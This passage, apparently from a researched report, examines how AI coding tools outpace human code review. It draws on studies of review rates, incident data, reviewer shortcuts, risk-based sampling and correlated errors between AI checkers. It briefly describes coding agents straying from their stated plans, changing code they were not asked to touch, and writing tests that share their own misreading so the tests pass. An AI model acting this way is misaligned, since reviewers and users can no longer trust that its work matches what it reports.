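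*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains the bottleneck with Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, which holds that speeding up one step does not speed up the whole process if a slower step stays the same. If the team insists on 30 minutes of review for every change, the queue grows by 80 changes a day. After two working weeks, 800 are waiting. Anyone who wants a change released then has a reason to ask for a quick approval, and this can lower the team's standard without anyone deciding to lower it.

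### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. AI probably caused much of the rise, but the researchers could not determine exactly how much.

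The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number that no person reviewed therefore grew roughly

$$3.1 \times \frac{0.32}{0.11} \approx 9\text{-fold.}$$

The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with a comment still rose about 1.7-fold, slightly faster than the number of reviewers, because there were so many more pull requests. The median reviewer continued to comment in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment as before. The company seems to have reached the limit of how much careful review its people could do and handled most of the additional work with silent approvals and AI. Some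 of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, though, since good code may need no comment.

None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only if someone notices the fault and reversing is the easiest fix, so the measure misses undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. Reversals per developer also rose 1.4-fold, even as their share of pull requests fell.

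The stable share has at least two explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught the defects that people no longer looked for, in which case the company depends heavily on those reviewers. Or the human reviews may never have caught many of these defects, in which case the company lost little by cutting them back. The company could find out which by randomly assigning similar low-risk changes to AI review alone or to both AI and human review, then counting the defects in each group several months later.

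Public projects show a similar decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower, at about 50%, before coding agents were common, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

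Review may also be least thorough where it would help most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people and AI wrote a change together, contributors who owned little of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's core members. These contributors may be making simpler changes, but they are also less likely to know what those changes could break.

### Why the other evidence seems to disagree

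Results from DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, are less reassuring. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. In a passage that the analyst firm RedMonk quotes, the report estimates that, of two otherwise similar people, the one who uses more AI will report faster delivery and better code but also less stable delivery. DORA calls delivery unstable when releases often fail or need urgent repair.

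These results come from June and July 2025, before some of the largest improvements in coding agents. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts that most organizations will have a temporary dip in productivity and stability, partly because of a "verification tax", the time people spend checking AI output. According to InfoQ (2026), the report still relies on the 2025 research for the link with instability. It therefore cannot show whether the dip has ended anywhere.

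The most alarming figures come from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and managing their AI tools, and so benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses data from 22,000 developers to compare the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, and merges without any review, human or AI, were 31.3% higher. Other changes between those periods could also have affected the results.

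The first of these figures is hard to reconcile with two others in the same report. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose 16.2%. If those came from the same teams, and the teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about

$$\frac{1.579}{1.162} - 1 \approx 36\%.$$

The measures may cover different companies, since Faros needed data from only six companies to report a measure. In that case both figures could be right, but neither should be taken as the industry rate. Faros also reported only statistically significant results, which tends to make the published effects larger than the real ones.

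*The AI code quality mirage* (2026), a newer report from Faros, covers the most recent 12 months and gives a rise of only 14.5% in incidents per pull request. However, monthly incidents rose 125.4%, and unreviewed merges rose 76.3%. The two incident figures would be consistent if the number of pull requests had roughly doubled.

If an average change is about as safe as it used to be, a team that ships twice as many changes should expect about twice as many failures. This makes the evidence less contradictory. At the company He and colleagues studied, output doubled while the share of changes that developers reversed stayed about the same. In the newer Faros data, each change is only slightly riskier, but there are far more incidents. The total number of failures affects both customers and the engineers called in at night to fix them.

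The same arithmetic may explain an odd result in a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Faros reports that 94% of the 200 technology leaders surveyed rated AI-written code above human code at review, although 78% had seen incidents increase. The leaders could be right about the typical change and still have more failures. Or, as Faros argues, the code may look better than it is because it is tidy and well named even when the logic is wrong.

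DORA and Faros also disagree about whether strong engineering practices protect teams that use AI. DORA's report, by DeBellis and colleagues, describes AI as an amplifier of both the strengths of good organizations and the problems of weak ones. Faros found that teams with strong engineering practices deteriorated as much as the others, and argues that surveys miss failures that show up later. That criticism is fair, but automatic records can also mislead, because teams that monitor their systems closely log more incidents. Neither source establishes whether strong practices protect a team when its output doubles.

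### The shortcuts reviewers take

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how developers cope when they have more code than they can read. It draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning as it worked, and they did most of their checking after it had finished.

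Reviewers found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they had not thought through the decisions behind it. They also had to restart the review after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others. If a 30-minute review leads to two rounds of corrections, and the reviewer rereads everything each time, the change takes 90 minutes to review. A team with 40 hours of review time a day could then review about 27 such changes instead of 80.

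Some developers saved time by checking that the agent's plan looked sensible and assuming the code followed it. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a reviewer who reads only the plan won't see where.

Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. A test shows only that the code does what the test's author expected, and the agent that wrote the code may also have written the test. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders over $100, and the agent misreads this as $100 or more. It writes the code that way, along with a test that expects a discount at exactly $100. The test passes because the code and the test are based on the same misreading. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers missed most of the defects that the automatic checks had let through.

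Developers relaxed their checks more readily when little was at stake. Several let agents work freely on prototypes, while one working on a larger shared system read and approved every line. Developers also split big tasks into small pieces that were easier to check. That habit may be hard to keep up as output grows, because the median pull request at the company studied by He and colleagues grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

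The interviews covered seventeen volunteers who use agents heavily, so they don't establish how common these shortcuts are, and agents have improved since. Better agents make the shortcuts safer on average but also harder to give up, because a developer who skips reading the output will usually face no consequences.

### Reviewing by risk and at random

A team that cannot review everything properly can decide in advance what deserves the most time. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, choosing which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Faros suggests that people review security, customer-facing services and other high-stakes code, that AI agents review the rest, and that no code merges until a person or an agent has reviewed it.

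The team with 160 changes could divide its 40 hours like this:

| Type of change | Changes a day | Human review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, such as payments or logins | 32 | 45 minutes each | 24.0 |
| Medium risk | 64 | 12 minutes each | 12.8 |
| Low risk, such as wording on a help page | 64 | 6 chosen at random, 30 minutes each | 3.0 |
| Total | 160 | | 39.8 |

The riskiest changes now get more review time than they did before output doubled, but this approach is vulnerable to errors in sorting changes by risk. At Cerro Grande, the crew based its preparations on a complexity score that was too low. Anthropic's August 2025 server change seemed routine, and a reviewer could easily have rated it low risk.

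Sorting changes by what they can affect is safer than sorting them by how their authors describe them. Software can check whether a change touches the payment system, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may also describe its change wrongly. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that a quarter of developers used AI to decide which parts of the code needed their attention. This could work well if the AI is good at spotting problems, but a part it wrongly ranks as safe may get no human attention.

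The six random reviews are there to test the sorting. Over 20 working days, reviewers would check 120 of the 1,280 low-risk changes. If they found no serious defects, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the defect rate at about

$$\frac{3}{120} = 2.5\%,$$

which would still allow for 32 defective changes a month. A random sample this small can reveal that the low-risk category has gone badly wrong, but it cannot show that the category is safe. It also catches fewer than one in ten of the defects there. The team has to choose the sample after the changes are finished, so that neither authors nor agents know which ones someone will read.

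A team can also limit the harm from defects that reviewers miss. After its monthly merged changes more than doubled, Spotify reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). An error budget can slow releases when too many failures reach customers.

A hospital has less room to skip reviews, because it cannot undo a dose of radiation the way it can restore an old version of a program. It could still spend more time on some reviews than on others. In radiotherapy, for instance, specialists could spend most of their time on the outlines of organs close to the tumor, where a small mistake matters more, and less on organs the beam will not come near.

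The simplest option is to produce less, or to produce it more carefully. Faros argues that adding reviewers treats a symptom and that companies should give agents better instructions and tests so that fewer mistakes reach review. Faros has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells tools for this purpose, but the made-up table at the start of this section supports part of it. If the share of defective changes fell by half, the team that doubled its review hours would again miss 0.8 defects a day. Even with better instructions, people would still need to review changes to measure whether the share had fallen.

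### When two checkers share a blind spot

Adding a second checker seems to be an efficient way to catch what the first one missed. If each misses 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both miss only 10% of 10%, or 1%. If some errors are hard for both of them, the benefit is smaller. When each checker misses a share $p$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

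$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is

$$0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.055.$$

Out of 1,000 errors, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but the correlated one catches only 45. That leaves 55 errors (5.5%) that get past both checkers, while someone who assumed independence would expect ten.

A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. If a second checker missed 30% of errors, independently of the first, the two together would leave $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3\%$ uncaught. That is fewer than with the correlated checker, even though the independent one misses three times as many errors on its own.

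Language models seem to share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% cannot be used as $\rho$ in the formula, because it comes from exam-style questions rather than code reviews and measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. Still, the result suggests that buying the second model from another vendor may not make the two checks independent. Litvak's experiment with planted errors also suggests that models share errors, since the errors that every AI system missed were all deletions of information.

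People and models tend to make different mistakes, as the study of combined medical diagnoses found, so a person is often a better second checker for an AI than another AI is. This advantage shrinks if the person relies on AI to check. In *Level Up!*, 79% of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. If the AI's summary leaves out the faulty part, the developer may never look there. Two people can also miss the same problem. Neither will notice a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a second reviewer who sees that a respected colleague has already approved a change may look less closely.

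A team can estimate how much two checkers' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 planted errors without letting either see the other's answers. If each misses 20 and the misses are independent, both should miss about two of the same errors. Eleven shared misses would suggest a correlation of about 0.5. The errors both miss also show where a different kind of checker may help, such as a test that an engineer writes from the original requirements without seeing the code.

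The second checker's mistakes also take up reviewers' time. In *Level Up!*, 89% of the developers checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves one mistaken comment on half of the 160 changes, and each comment takes six minutes to dismiss. That uses eight of the team's 40 hours every day. A team should count this time before deciding that AI review saves its reviewers time.

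### People who watch the limits of the automation

Some organizations have worked for years with more output than people could review. *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen, 2019) studies a company that protects its customers' computers from malicious software. Such a company has to judge far more files than its staff could read, so software makes most of the decisions. The paper links the danger in this to the "frame problem". A program works within a fixed set of assumptions about what matters, and it cannot reliably tell when something outside them has become important.

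The company therefore kept staff watching its automated operations for signs that the software's assumptions no longer held, such as a new kind of attack. When staff found such signs, they changed the system. Of the five practices, this is mostly sensitivity to operations, focused on the conditions under which the automation works instead of on each decision it makes.

The case has some of the same weaknesses as the Berkeley studies. It covers one company that already operated reliably, so it cannot show that the arrangement caused the reliability. Opponents were also constantly trying to get past the company's software, which gave staff regular evidence of where it failed. A team that ships ordinary business software gets less of this evidence, and a hospital may get hardly any. The researchers also had no reason in 2019 to consider agents that can write both the product and its tests.

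A software team could still copy the division of work. Suppose it lets AI approve low-risk changes alone because those changes cannot reach customer data, the tests cover the affected features, and anyone can undo a change within ten minutes. Any of these assumptions can stop being true, so an engineer could spend two hours a week testing them, for example by trying to reach customer data from a supposedly low-risk part of the system, breaking a feature on a copy to see whether the tests fail, and timing a rollback. If an assumption fails, the team should return the affected changes to human review until someone fixes the problem, even if that means releasing less.
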